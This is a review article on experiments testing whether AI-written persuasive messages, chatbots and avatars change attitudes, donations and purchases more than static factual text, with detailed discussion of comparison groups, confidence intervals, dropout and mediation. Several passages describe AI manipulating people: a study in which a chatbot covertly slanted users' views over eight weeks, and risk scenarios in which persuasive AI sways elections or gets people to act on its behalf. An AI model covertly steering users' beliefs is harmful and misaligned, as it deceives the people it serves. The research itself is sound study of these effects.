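# Do AI-generated messages change behaviour more than static factual text? The experimental evidence

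## What is compared, and what counts as a change in behaviour

AI persuasion is the use of AI-written text to change what people believe, intend or do. The text comes mostly from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of writing and can produce a fundraising appeal, a campaign message or one side of a conversation. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers have tested such text in experiments on politics, public health, marketing, conspiracy beliefs and charity. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the results in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* and found that the systems often persuaded people as well as humans did, and sometimes better.

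Much of the interest comes from fear of misuse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, counts persuasive AI among the classic risk scenarios, since it could threaten elections by talking people into things they would not otherwise believe or do, and a system that cannot yet act in the world by itself could get people to act for it. The low price adds to the worry. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that LLM persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

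Leaflets and web pages are also cheap, so cheap AI text is a new danger to the extent that it influences people more than information they could already read. How many people it reaches matters too, but that is a separate question from its effect on a reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to possible benefits, which they think depend on what AI persuasion displaces.

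It is hard to tell from the published results how much more AI-generated messages change behaviour than static factual text does. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security. One reason is that experiments with similar headlines often compare different things.

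### Five comparison conditions

The comparison condition is whatever people who did not get the AI message received instead. The "effect" is the AI group's result minus the comparison group's result. Five comparison conditions are common.

| Comparison condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole effect of receiving a message, including the reminder that the issue exists and any facts in the text |
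| Unrelated chat with an AI | The same, minus any effect of simply spending time with a chatbot |
| Static factual text | What the AI message adds to plain information |
| Static AI message | What a live exchange adds to a fixed text by an AI |
| Human-written appeal | Whether the AI does a persuader's job better or worse than a person |

In a hypothetical experiment, 20% of people donate after no message, 26% after a charity's fact sheet and 28% after an appeal by an AI. The AI appeal raises the donation rate by 8 percentage points compared with no message and by 2 compared with the fact sheet. Either figure could be reported accurately, but the fact sheet alone produces 6 of the 8 points.

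In real experiments, too, the measured effect depends on the comparison. In a study of propaganda by Goldstein and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues describe, 24.4% of people who saw no article agreed with a given claim. Agreement was 43.5% among people who read an article by GPT-3, an early language model, and about 47% among those who read real propaganda by human authors. The GPT-3 article therefore raised agreement by 19 percentage points compared with no article, but was slightly less persuasive than the human writing. The study as described doesn't show how a neutral page of facts would have performed.

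The unrelated-chat control is less strict than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group talk with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, which guards against the possibility that ten minutes with a pleasant chatbot makes people more agreeable on any subject. But the neutral chat contains no facts about the issue, so the persuasive AI's advantage over it still includes any effect a fact sheet might have had.

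*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared participants whose chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up with participants who had an unmodified chatbot. Those with the unmodified chatbot could presumably still ask it about the policy and get an ordinary answer, so the difference between the groups comes closer to the effect of the slant alone.

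A static factual text is the right comparison for the misuse question, as in a trial that compared AI-written letters from the future with a factual report. The text has to be good, because three bland sentences are easier to outperform than a page of relevant evidence, and an AI that outperforms them may do so only by supplying more facts.

### The ladder of outcomes

The outcome researchers measured matters as much as the comparison they made. It helps to rank outcomes by how much each requires of the participant.

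Attitudes, including support for policies, are the first level of outcome. A participant reads or hears an argument and then marks how far they agree that, say, the minimum wage should rise. Some studies instead ask people how convincing they found the message. This is a weaker measure because people are rating the text, and their ratings can overstate its effect on them.

Other experiments measure intentions. Noels and colleagues list some that asked people whether they would watch a film an AI had recommended, or act on legal advice. They warn that purely hypothetical intentions can be poor predictors of real actions.

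The third rung is incentivised choices, decisions within a study that require participants to give something up. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, and promised to pass on the donations. They argue that donating is a different kind of act from stating a belief in an anonymous survey, which usually has no consequences for anyone. They also place their measure at the low end of costly behaviour, which seems fair given the small sum.

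Real acts rank above these, such as signing an actual petition, giving one's own money or getting vaccinated. Behaviour over time ranks highest. Few AI studies measure it, though Noels and colleagues mention a five-week study of people using an app to reduce problematic smartphone use and a three-week trial of mindfulness exercises.

Evidence that a message changes attitudes does not establish that it changes behaviour, because the two effects can be uncorrelated. Yet most of the evidence is about attitudes. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change of attitude between two surveys, while communication researchers also count behaviour and lasting change. Of the twelve estimates that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pool in *A Meta-Analysis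 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, ten concern attitudes or ratings of the message, one concerns an intention, and one concerns behaviour, measured by whether people taking a quiz chose the answer their persuader argued for.

### Reading the numbers

Randomisation means assigning messages to participants by chance. If 300 of 2,000 participants already give to charity every month, random assignment will put about 150 of them in each of two groups. It also roughly balances traits that nobody measured. A later difference between the groups then comes from the message or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

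A preregistration is a public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analyses, made before anyone examines the data. Readers can use it to check whether the headline outcome is the one the researchers planned to test. This matters because a study that tests 20 unrelated outcomes will find about one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold even if the message has no effect.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 20% to 25% is 5 points, but a 25% increase in relative terms. Studies also use points to measure different things. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report 20 points in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, meaning that 20 more people in every hundred support the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues report 8 points on a policy question, meaning that average agreement moved 8 steps along a scale from 0 to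 100, which could happen without anyone changing sides. In their donation experiment, a point is a penny out of a £1 bonus.

A standardised effect divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers (the standard deviation, or SD), so that studies using different scales can be compared. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a gap of 5 points is an effect of 0.2. Kalla reports that eight weeks of the quietly slanted chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. SDs don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, because an attitude can shift without changing a person's yes-or-no answer.

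A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, usually at the 95% level. In the invented charity example, with 1,000 people in each group, the AI appeal's lead of 8 points over no message has an interval of roughly 4 to 12, so the appeal clearly had an effect. Its lead of 2 points over the fact sheet has an interval of roughly −2 to 6. This is a null result because the experiment detected no difference between the two messages, but a true advantage of 5 points would fit the data about as well as a slight disadvantage. The same trial can therefore produce a clear positive result or a null result, depending on whether researchers compare the AI appeal with no message or with the fact sheet.

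### AI against human persuaders

Whether AI persuades better than people is a separate question from whether it adds anything to plain facts. If a human-written appeal had brought in 24% of the readers in the invented example, the AI message would have done better by 4 percentage points, but the fact sheet would also have done better than the human appeal.

For some years, reviews found AI about as persuasive as people overall. Huang and Wang reached this result in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* by pooling 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants, on AI communicators ranging from virtual assistants to robot journalists. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with people. The average standardised effect was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

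About 76% of the variation among the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The AI model, the format and the topic did not clearly explain these differences individually, but together they explained about 82% of the variation between studies, with live conversation doing better than single messages. However, the analysis fitted five coefficients to twelve data points, which can explain a lot of variation by chance, as Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge. Their search also ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

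A partial repeat shows how much such averages depend on the studies and comparisons included. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents run a meta-analysis of nearly the same question, which gave an average of 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) from eight studies. They attribute the gap mainly to which papers the system found, including one it should have left out. They had also asked about "non-LLM or human-authored" control messages, a broader comparison than human persuaders alone, which may have contributed.

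AI was more persuasive in most of the newer experiments. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how far four models could raise support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition. Compared with an unrelated video, conversations with the models raised support by 20.3 points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Earlier work in a similar setting had found no clear difference. The comparison was uneven, because the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the human had at most a minute. The result is therefore better evidence about how chatbots compare with campaign advertisements than about how AI compares with people.

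When messages are static, AI's lead over human writers is small. Caffier and colleagues compared appeals of up to 280 characters written by a model and by people. In the first of two preregistered experiments, the average AI appeal received 14.2% of a participant's bonus and the average human appeal 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Every participant saw six appeals side by side and split one bonus among them, so the experiments show which appeals received more money but not whether AI appeals raised the total. They also had no comparison condition with factual text or no message.

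Hackenburg and colleagues ran the comparison most favourable to human persuaders so far. In live text conversations on policy, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did (95% interval 6.7 to 9.7), 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the donation experiment, people who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more of their £1 than people who talked with canvassers.

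The AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length and compared it with debaters who had since received extra coaching. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the human and AI conditions, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims, more so than with the number of accurate claims.

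Hackenburg and colleagues had no group that simply read the facts. That comparison matters more if the AI's effect came mostly from the number of claims it made, because a static text with many facts might then achieve much of the same effect, at least on policy attitudes. It might also fall short, because a conversation can bring up the fact that a particular person cares about, and because someone who will answer a chatbot for 14 minutes may not read a fact sheet to the end.

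## Testing a story against a factual report: AI-written letters from the future

Researchers tested human-written stories about climate change before anyone tried AI-written ones, and a few compared the stories with plain facts. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports a British experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,085 adults to five groups. One group read 800 to 900 words adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Three groups received a piece of climate fiction ("cli-fi") as text, audio or animation. It follows a man called George through a day on which he eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition asking his organisation to aim for net-zero emissions. The control group read a story about George's day that didn't mention the environment.

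Average support for ten climate policies, on a scale from 1 to 7, was higher after the factual text (4.78) than after the written story (4.45), which did no better than the unrelated story. The difference between the factual text and the written story was 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.40). People who read the facts also reported stronger intentions to do things like making a family picnic meatless. They felt much sadder and guiltier than people who read the story, so a factual text can stir emotions too. The policy result is modest evidence that facts persuade better, because the interval nearly reaches zero and the study measured several outcomes. It does count against assuming that a story will always persuade better than facts.

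Donations followed a different pattern. Participants could give any part of their £1 earnings to an environmental charity, and the researchers paid out 20 times the chosen amounts for five people drawn at random. They detected no difference in donations among people who read the facts, the climate story or the unrelated story. People who watched the animation gave 47 pence on average, against 39 pence in the control group, which read the unrelated story. The 8 pence gap therefore compares the video with an unrelated story, not with the facts. The overall test for differences among the three fiction formats and the control group was only marginal (p = 0.09).

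Earlier studies that compared climate stories with facts had mixed results, according to the review in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*. In a study of 158 Americans, Morris and colleagues found that a story about a woman reducing her waste led to more recycling and donating than information about waste did. Wong-Parodi and Feygina studied 438 people and found no difference in donations or email sign-ups between emotional stories and scientific information about Arctic warming. The stories also seemed to weaken people's intentions to act.

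### Climate message megastudies

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is a megastudy, which tests many messages at once on the same outcomes and against the same control group. It tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while the control group read a passage of literature. The intervention that made climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

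Vlasceanu and colleagues measured behaviour with a dull task. Participants could screen up to eight pages of numbers, and each completed page paid for a real tree. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of pages completed, and four, including the letter, appeared to reduce it. Those four also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When they adjusted for time spent, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the reductions remained.

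A megastudy of 13,000 Americans had a similar result, according to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, an initiative against misinformation. The messages changed beliefs about climate change but not donations to environmental causes. An appeal to keep American land pure was among the most successful at changing beliefs.

That kind of appeal did increase giving in a newer and larger American study. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 people, with a control group that watched a video about tying knots. A message about keeping America's natural monuments pure and sacred raised real donations by 7% of the maximum amount (interval 4% to 10%), or 0.18 SD. The donation analysis was exploratory and this was the best result among 17 messages, so the estimate may be somewhat high. Still, messages often change beliefs without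 changing donations, though there are exceptions. As far as their control conditions are described, none of the three megastudies compared its messages with a neutral fact sheet.

### One pair of futures in three forms

Letters from the future are meant to make climate change seem less psychologically distant, meaning less remote in time, place or likelihood, or less like something that happens to other people. Bringing it closer had worked in some earlier tests. In another tournament of messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) found that asking people to imagine a future involving themselves or someone close to them worked best, although it measured intentions, not behaviour. A language model can describe such a future for readers, with their own families in it, so that they don't have to imagine it themselves.

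A preregistered online experiment with American parents tested this against a report. Every parent could open two scenarios set in 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policy and one in which it had rejected it, and chose which to view first. What differed between the groups was the form:

- The control group got a "status report" in bullet points, under headings such as energy and quality of life.
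- A second group got letters by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in the voice of a stranger living in 2050.
- The third group got nearly the same letters, but from the parent's own child, now grown up.

The hopeful report describes stabilised temperatures and recovering forests. In the hopeful letter, the writer hikes among butterflies in a former dustbowl. In the bleak letter, the same hike leads to a park ruined by wildfire and drought.

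After reading, parents rated their support for climate policy in general and for eight measures, including taxing coal and oil, subsidising renewable and nuclear energy, raising income tax and cutting military spending. On top of a $2 fee, they also received a $0.50 bonus, which they had to either keep or donate in full to One Tree Planted, a reforestation charity. Unlike the number-screening task, this choice takes no time, so a long message can't reduce giving just by using up people's patience for further work.

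The control text is factual only in a limited sense, because it describes the same invented futures as the letters and nobody can yet check claims about 2050. The appendix also lists it among the AI-generated messages. The trial therefore tests whether an emotional, personal form adds anything to a neutral one when the scenario is roughly the same. It doesn't test whether AI writes better letters than people do, or how the letters would compare with a page of evidence about today's climate.

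The letters and reports are also not closely matched. The letters are several times as long, and they argue for the policies. The report mentions that taxes need to rise, whereas the letter-writer calls the rise a small price to pay and credits the policies with a better life. If anything, the extra argument should have made the letters more effective.

### Results, and what the intervals leave open

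| Outcome | Report | Stranger's letters | Child's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents analysed | 660 | 514 | 480 |
| General policy support (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Average support for the eight policies (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.47 | 5.43 |
| Gave the bonus away | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Empathy with people in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
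| Perceived likelihood of the bad future | 4.98 | 5.16 | 5.08 |
| Motivation to act | 3.54 | 3.45 | 3.49 |

Relative to the report, the stranger's letters changed general policy support by an estimated −0.01 points and the child's letters by −0.05. The group averages and spreads imply 95% intervals of about −0.20 to 0.18 for the stranger's letters and −0.25 to 0.15 for the child's. The letters also made no detectable difference to support for any of the eight separate policies.

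These intervals exclude an advantage for the letters of more than about 0.11 SD, far below the 0.36 SD that Kalla found for one openly persuasive AI conversation (against a different comparison condition). They also exclude a disadvantage as large as the British story's 0.21 SD. Smaller effects remain possible. The 2.6-point gain from the best intervention in the 63-country study would be about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, close to the upper end of both intervals. Support was also already high in the report group, which left many parents little room to increase theirs.

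The donation result is much less certain. The letters raised the share of parents who gave by 3 to 4 percentage points, with intervals of roughly −2 to 9 for the stranger's letters and −2 to 10 for the child's. Combining the two letter groups gives a gain of 4 points (interval −1 to 9). The data are therefore consistent with a small loss, no effect, or a gain large enough to be valuable to a charity. The top of that range is about 0.2 SD, which matches the most successful donation message in Goldwert and colleagues' study. Reliably detecting a true gain of 4 points would take about 2,500 parents per group.

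A letter written as if from the reader's own child did no better than one from a stranger. Policy support and empathy were slightly lower and the donation rate was 0.6 points higher, but none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The letters were only lightly personalised, though. In the sample letters, the child gives a name, an age and a city, addresses the parent as "dad" and mentions a wedding. Most of the other sentences match the stranger's letter almost word for word.

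The study also had no group that read nothing about climate, so equal scores could mean that the report and the letters raised support equally, or that none of them had any effect.

### More empathy, the same support

The letters did have an emotional effect. Empathy with people living in 2050 was 0.63 points higher after the stranger's letters than after the report, and 0.54 points higher after the child's. Both differences are about 0.4 SD and clearly more than chance. Parents with more empathy also supported climate policy more strongly, so it is odd that policy support did not change.

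One possible explanation is that the letters made the good future seem less likely. Compared with parents who read the report, those who read the stranger's letters rated it 0.42 points less likely, and those who read the child's letters rated it 0.30 points less likely. The researchers suggest that presenting two contrasting futures in one message may have made the better one seem harder to reach. Parents may have cared more about people in 2050 but become less confident that policy would help them, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

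The researchers examined this kind of explanation with mediation analysis, which tries to split a message's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, such as empathy, and the part that doesn't. In their model, each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more policy support. The stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63 points, so at that rate support would be expected to rise by about 0.33 points. Actual support didn't rise, so the model assigned the letters a negative "direct" association of −0.31.

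The negative figure is largely a result of arithmetic, so the two figures may not reflect two real effects that offset each other. The parts have to add up to the total effect, which was about zero, so if one part is positive the rest must be negative. Whether the positive part is real depends on whether empathy causes support, and the experiment randomised letters, not empathy. Some parents may be both more empathetic and more supportive of climate policy because of their politics or upbringing. If that explains the whole correlation, raising someone's empathy with a letter wouldn't change their support, and there would be no positive effect to offset.

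The negative direct association can appear even if the letters don't reduce support for climate policy. Suppose the model compares two parents who both score 6 on empathy, one from each group. The parent in the report group reached 6 without a letter, so she was probably more caring to begin with and more inclined to support climate policy. The letter reader will therefore look less supportive than her.

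The effect sizes also don't fit the cancelling explanation especially well. In a separate, non-preregistered model, each additional point of perceived likelihood of the good future was associated with 0.25 points more policy support. At that rate, a drop of 0.42 would lower support by about 0.1 points, roughly a third of what empathy supposedly added. This is only a rough check because the two models adjust for different things, but it leaves most of the supposed loss unexplained. A simpler explanation is that the letters increased empathy but not motivation to act, which was strongly correlated with policy support (0.57 points of support for each point of motivation). The letters were also meant to make the future more vivid and people in 2050 feel socially closer, but they did neither.

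The donation result may be less puzzling. Each additional point of empathy was associated with a donation rate about 5 percentage points higher, so the extra empathy would predict a gain of around 3 percentage points. The researchers observed a similar gain, but their sample was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

A more thorough kind of personalisation did make distant risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about how a future event might affect their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, generates an opening and suggests continuations that they can accept or ignore. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans either used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants, read an expert-written story in favour of science funding, or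 used the system to write about something unrelated. A second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design for a story about a cyberattack on satellites.

Compared with the expert-written story, co-writing raised closeness by 0.36 SD in the first experiment and 0.38 SD in the second. It improved attitudes to policy by 0.16 SD and 0.54 SD, respectively. Compared with unrelated writing, the gain in attitudes to science funding was 0.10 SD, with an interval that included zero. The effect on closeness was therefore almost the same in both experiments, while the effect on policy attitudes was much larger in the second, though the attitude questions had also changed. There was no fact-sheet group, and the outcomes were opinions and stated willingness to act.

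Ashkinaze and colleagues state that their mediation estimates can't establish cause, because they did not randomise closeness. They also tested how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to link closeness and attitudes to explain away the indirect effect. The parts of closeness and attitudes that the model left unexplained would have to correlate at about 0.40 in the science experiment and at 0.56 or more in the satellite experiment. A link that strong is possible, especially when people answer both sets of questions in one sitting. In the science experiment, the estimated effect through closeness, compared with unrelated writing, was 0.33, more than three times the total effect on attitudes. As with the letters, the remaining effect in the model must be negative for the two to add up to the total.

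### Who was left in the analysis

The most serious weakness of the letters trial is how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They recruited 3,000 parents, kept 2,422, and then analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both scenarios. The rule is understandable, because the message consisted of two contrasting futures, and a parent who opened only one had not received it as designed and would have had trouble answering questions about both.

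Parents decided whether to open the second scenario after they had been randomised, and the first one may have influenced that decision. Each message may put off a different kind of reader, which can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

In a hypothetical trial, half of the 1,000 parents in each group are worried about climate change. Worried parents donate 60% of the time and the others 30%, whatever they read. Everyone in the report group opens both short reports, and 45% of them donate. In the letter group, all the worried parents open both letters, but half of the others stop after one. If the analysis counts only parents who opened both, the letter group shrinks to 500 worried parents, of whom 300 donate, and 250 others, of whom 75 donate. Their donation rate is 50%, so the letters seem to raise giving by 5 points even though they had no effect on anyone. If the most worried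 parents had stopped early instead, perhaps because the bleak letter upset them, the same rule would have made the letters look less effective than they were.

The actual group sizes suggest that something like this happened. If each parent had an equal chance of being in each group, about 551 of the 1,654 should have been in each. Instead, there were 660 in the report group, 514 in the group given the stranger's letters and 480 in the group given the child's. Chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in ten million trials. Unless the researchers deliberately assigned more parents to the report, readers of the letters were more likely to drop out of the analysis, and an obvious possible reason is the letters' length.

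The appendix is somewhat reassuring, because the parents who remained had similar politics, education and income in all three groups and differed only slightly in age. But the table doesn't include patience or prior concern about the climate, which are more likely reasons for opening a second letter. It also covers only the 1,654 analysed parents, with no original group sizes or results for the full sample. The appendix's robustness checks add background characteristics to the same restricted analysis. Some of the earlier exclusions may raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a comprehension question and one of the attention checks came after the messages.

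Goldwert and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because dropout rates differed slightly between their conditions. They tested how much this mattered in two ways. Inverse-probability weighting, which gives extra weight to the remaining participants who most resemble those who left, barely changed the results, but it can only correct for traits that the researchers measured. Lee bounds, a stricter test, trim the group that kept more people until the retention rates match, once by removing its highest scorers and once by removing its lowest, to see how much the result could change. The effects of the purity message and two other leading interventions remained statistically significant under this test, but some weaker effects did not.

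A rough version of the second test is possible for the letters trial, assuming that the groups began at equal size. The report group retained 146 more parents than the group that received the stranger's letters. If all 146 extra parents kept their bonus, the donation rate among the comparable report readers would be about 60%, and the letters would have reduced giving by nearly 10 points. If all 146 were donors, that rate would be 31%, and the letters would have increased giving by 19 points. For the child's letters, the effect ranges from −13 to 24 points. The true effects are very unlikely to lie at either extreme, but these ranges are much wider than the ordinary confidence intervals, which allow only for chance.

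The researchers have posted their raw data and code, so anyone could rerun the comparison with all 2,422 parents in the groups they were first assigned to. That would estimate the effect of sending people the letters, whether or not they read both. A charity or campaign would want that estimate because some of the people it writes to may not read to the end.

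## Separating the effect of the story from the effect of conversation

Parents who read a letter from 2050 could not ask questions, such as what a carbon tax would do to their heating bill. In newer experiments, people can talk with the storyteller, sometimes aloud, and at least one talking character has done better than a static factual text.

Suppose people who talk with an AI whale about plastic plan to buy less of it than people who read a fact sheet. This result is hard to interpret because a talking character differs from a fact sheet in many ways. It speaks in the first person, often as someone being harmed, and it responds to what people write or say. It may also have a voice and a face, take up more of people's time, and mention facts that the sheet leaves out. A recording of the whale, a plain chatbot, or another five minutes of reading might have worked equally well. To find out,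 researchers have to test the effects of these differences separately.

### A scientific text, an animal's story and a conversation

In *OceanChat*, Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes (2025) tested the effect of the story separately by dividing 900 people into three groups. One group read scientific information about the ocean, and another read a story told by a sea animal. The third group talked with the animal, presented as an animated character with a voice, and a language model generated its replies.

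Comparing the story with the scientific text shows what a first-person narrative adds. Comparing the live conversation with the story shows the combined effect of the exchange, the voice and the animation.

| Outcome | Static story compared with scientific text | Conversation compared with scientific text |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions (5-point scale) | +0.039, not distinguishable from chance | +0.173 |
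| Choice of sustainable products | +0.115, not distinguishable from chance | +0.342 (p = 0.031) |
| Policy support | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Self-reported behaviour | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Sharing (two measures) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Only the conversation raised intentions, by about 4% of the response scale. The product-choice result is less certain. Its p-value of 0.031 implies an interval from about 0.03 to 0.65 and is modest evidence in a study with at least six outcomes. The result for self-reported behaviour is little evidence either way, because participants answered straight after the message and had no time to change their habits.

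A statistically significant effect for the conversation and a non-significant one for the story don't show that the two reliably differ. On product choice, the conversation's advantage over the story is 0.227. If that comparison is about as precise as the one with the scientific text, its interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the story may have done as well as the conversation. The gap in intentions is 0.134 points.

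The analyses also included 683 to 782 people, depending on the outcome, which leaves out 13% to 24% of those recruited. Selective dropout may have distorted the comparison, as in the letters trial.

### Adjusting for ratings taken after the message

Researchers often adjust their estimates for things they measured before the message, such as age or earlier attitudes. This makes the estimates more precise, and it is safe because the message can't change anything measured before it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also adjusted for ratings that people gave after the message, including likeability. The messages could change these ratings, and the static story raised likeability more than the conversation did.

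Adjusting for such a rating can remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. If a story strengthens people's intentions by making them fond of a whale, comparing people who are equally fond of it excludes that part of the effect.

Such an adjustment can also produce an apparent effect where there is none, as adjusting for empathy may have done in the letters trial. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people read a fact sheet and 1,000 read a whale's story, and neither text changes anyone's intentions. Half of each group are animal lovers, who average 4 on a 5-point scale of intentions, while everyone else averages 3. The animal lovers like whichever text they get. None of the others who read the fact sheet like it, but half of those who read the story do.

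Among people who liked their text, the fact-sheet readers are all animal lovers and average 4.0. The story readers include 250 people who are not, so they average 3.67. Among those who disliked their text, both groups average 3.0. A standard regression that adjusts for liking combines these comparisons and estimates that the story lowered intentions by 0.21 points. The true effect is zero, which a simple comparison of the two full groups would have shown, since both average 3.5. The false effect is larger than the 0.173 points that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report for conversation.

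In this study, adjusting for likeability would probably make the static story look less effective than it was. The story raised likeability most, so if people who like the animal also tend to have stronger intentions, the adjustment removes more of the story's effect than of the conversation's. It could therefore understate both formats' gains over the scientific text and overstate the conversation's lead over the story. The other ratings in the models may shift the estimates in other directions. Comparing the three groups directly, or adjusting only for measures taken before the messages were shown, would avoid the problem.

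### Plastic use, with real and simulated people

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) also compared static statements with chatbots in *From Synthetic to Human*, a study of plastic consumption. They gave 1,200 real people a static statement, a standard chatbot or a personalised chatbot. Among the 1,129 whose answers they analysed, changes in attitude were close to zero, with two small exceptions. Those exceptions could easily have arisen by chance, because the study tested many combinations of three formats and four persuasive strategies.

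The static statements used the same persuasive strategies as the chatbots, such as appealing to moral values or to the reader's future self, rather than presenting neutral facts. The study therefore tests whether conversation adds anything to a persuasive text. It found little sign that conversation does, though it could have missed a small advantage. If the formats had equal numbers of people, each had about 376, which is enough to detect a difference of around 0.2 SD most of the time but not a difference of 0.1 SD.

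Doudkin and colleagues also ran the experiment on 2,400 simulated participants, half based on data from real participants and half on invented personas. Both groups changed their answers significantly after the messages. The simulations based on real participants came closer to the human results but still overestimated the effects.

Some of the study's regressions pool real and simulated participants, so a difference between chatbots and static statements in those models could come largely from the simulated participants' responses. Only the separate results for real people are evidence about persuasion, and those are close to null.

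Another experiment suggests that the content of a conversation matters more than having one. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a chatbot tailored to climate action with an ordinary chatbot, a web search and no intervention. Only the tailored chatbot raised people's intentions. The web search is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise use one, but it isn't a static factual text, since each person finds different pages.

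### Speaking avatars and a text chatbot

A later experiment, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), showed the contribution of voice and image more clearly because each character had access to the same facts. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the control group had no conversation. The researchers told participants that the famous avatars were simulations.

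Each conversation had to last at least five minutes. The system gave all five characters the same block of facts about packaging and plastic. Each character could bring up a comparison between refills and new bottles once, and was supposed to give other figures only if asked.

Before and after the conversation, participants visited a mock shop and chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). One product in each pair had less packaging. Participants didn't pay for or receive anything, so the choices were not incentivised.

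| Group | Rise in sustainable choices, out of four | Adjusted difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |

The avatars raised the number of sustainable choices by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four, or 10 to 15 percentage points. The text chatbot had no detectable effect. These estimates adjust for earlier choices and personal characteristics. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn left the credibility ratings people gave afterwards out of the main models, which avoids the distortion in the OceanChat analysis.

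The control group's choices improved by more than half an item without any conversation, perhaps because people worked out what the task was about or became used to it. In a study that measured only the change from before to after, the text chatbot would have appeared to cause a gain of 0.62, although the control group improved by almost as much.

The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot comes closest to isolating the effect of the spoken, visible format. Neither was a known figure, their instructions were similar, and both conversations had to last at least five minutes. The unnamed woman raised sustainable choices by 0.40 more than the chatbot did (interval 0.10 to 0.67). Time spent with an AI is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The preregistration did not list this comparison individually, but it remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

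| Condition | First-person character | Live exchange | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues: scientific text | No | No | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues: animal's story | Yes | No | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues: conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: text chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: unnamed avatar | No | Yes | Yes |
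| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: whale avatar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

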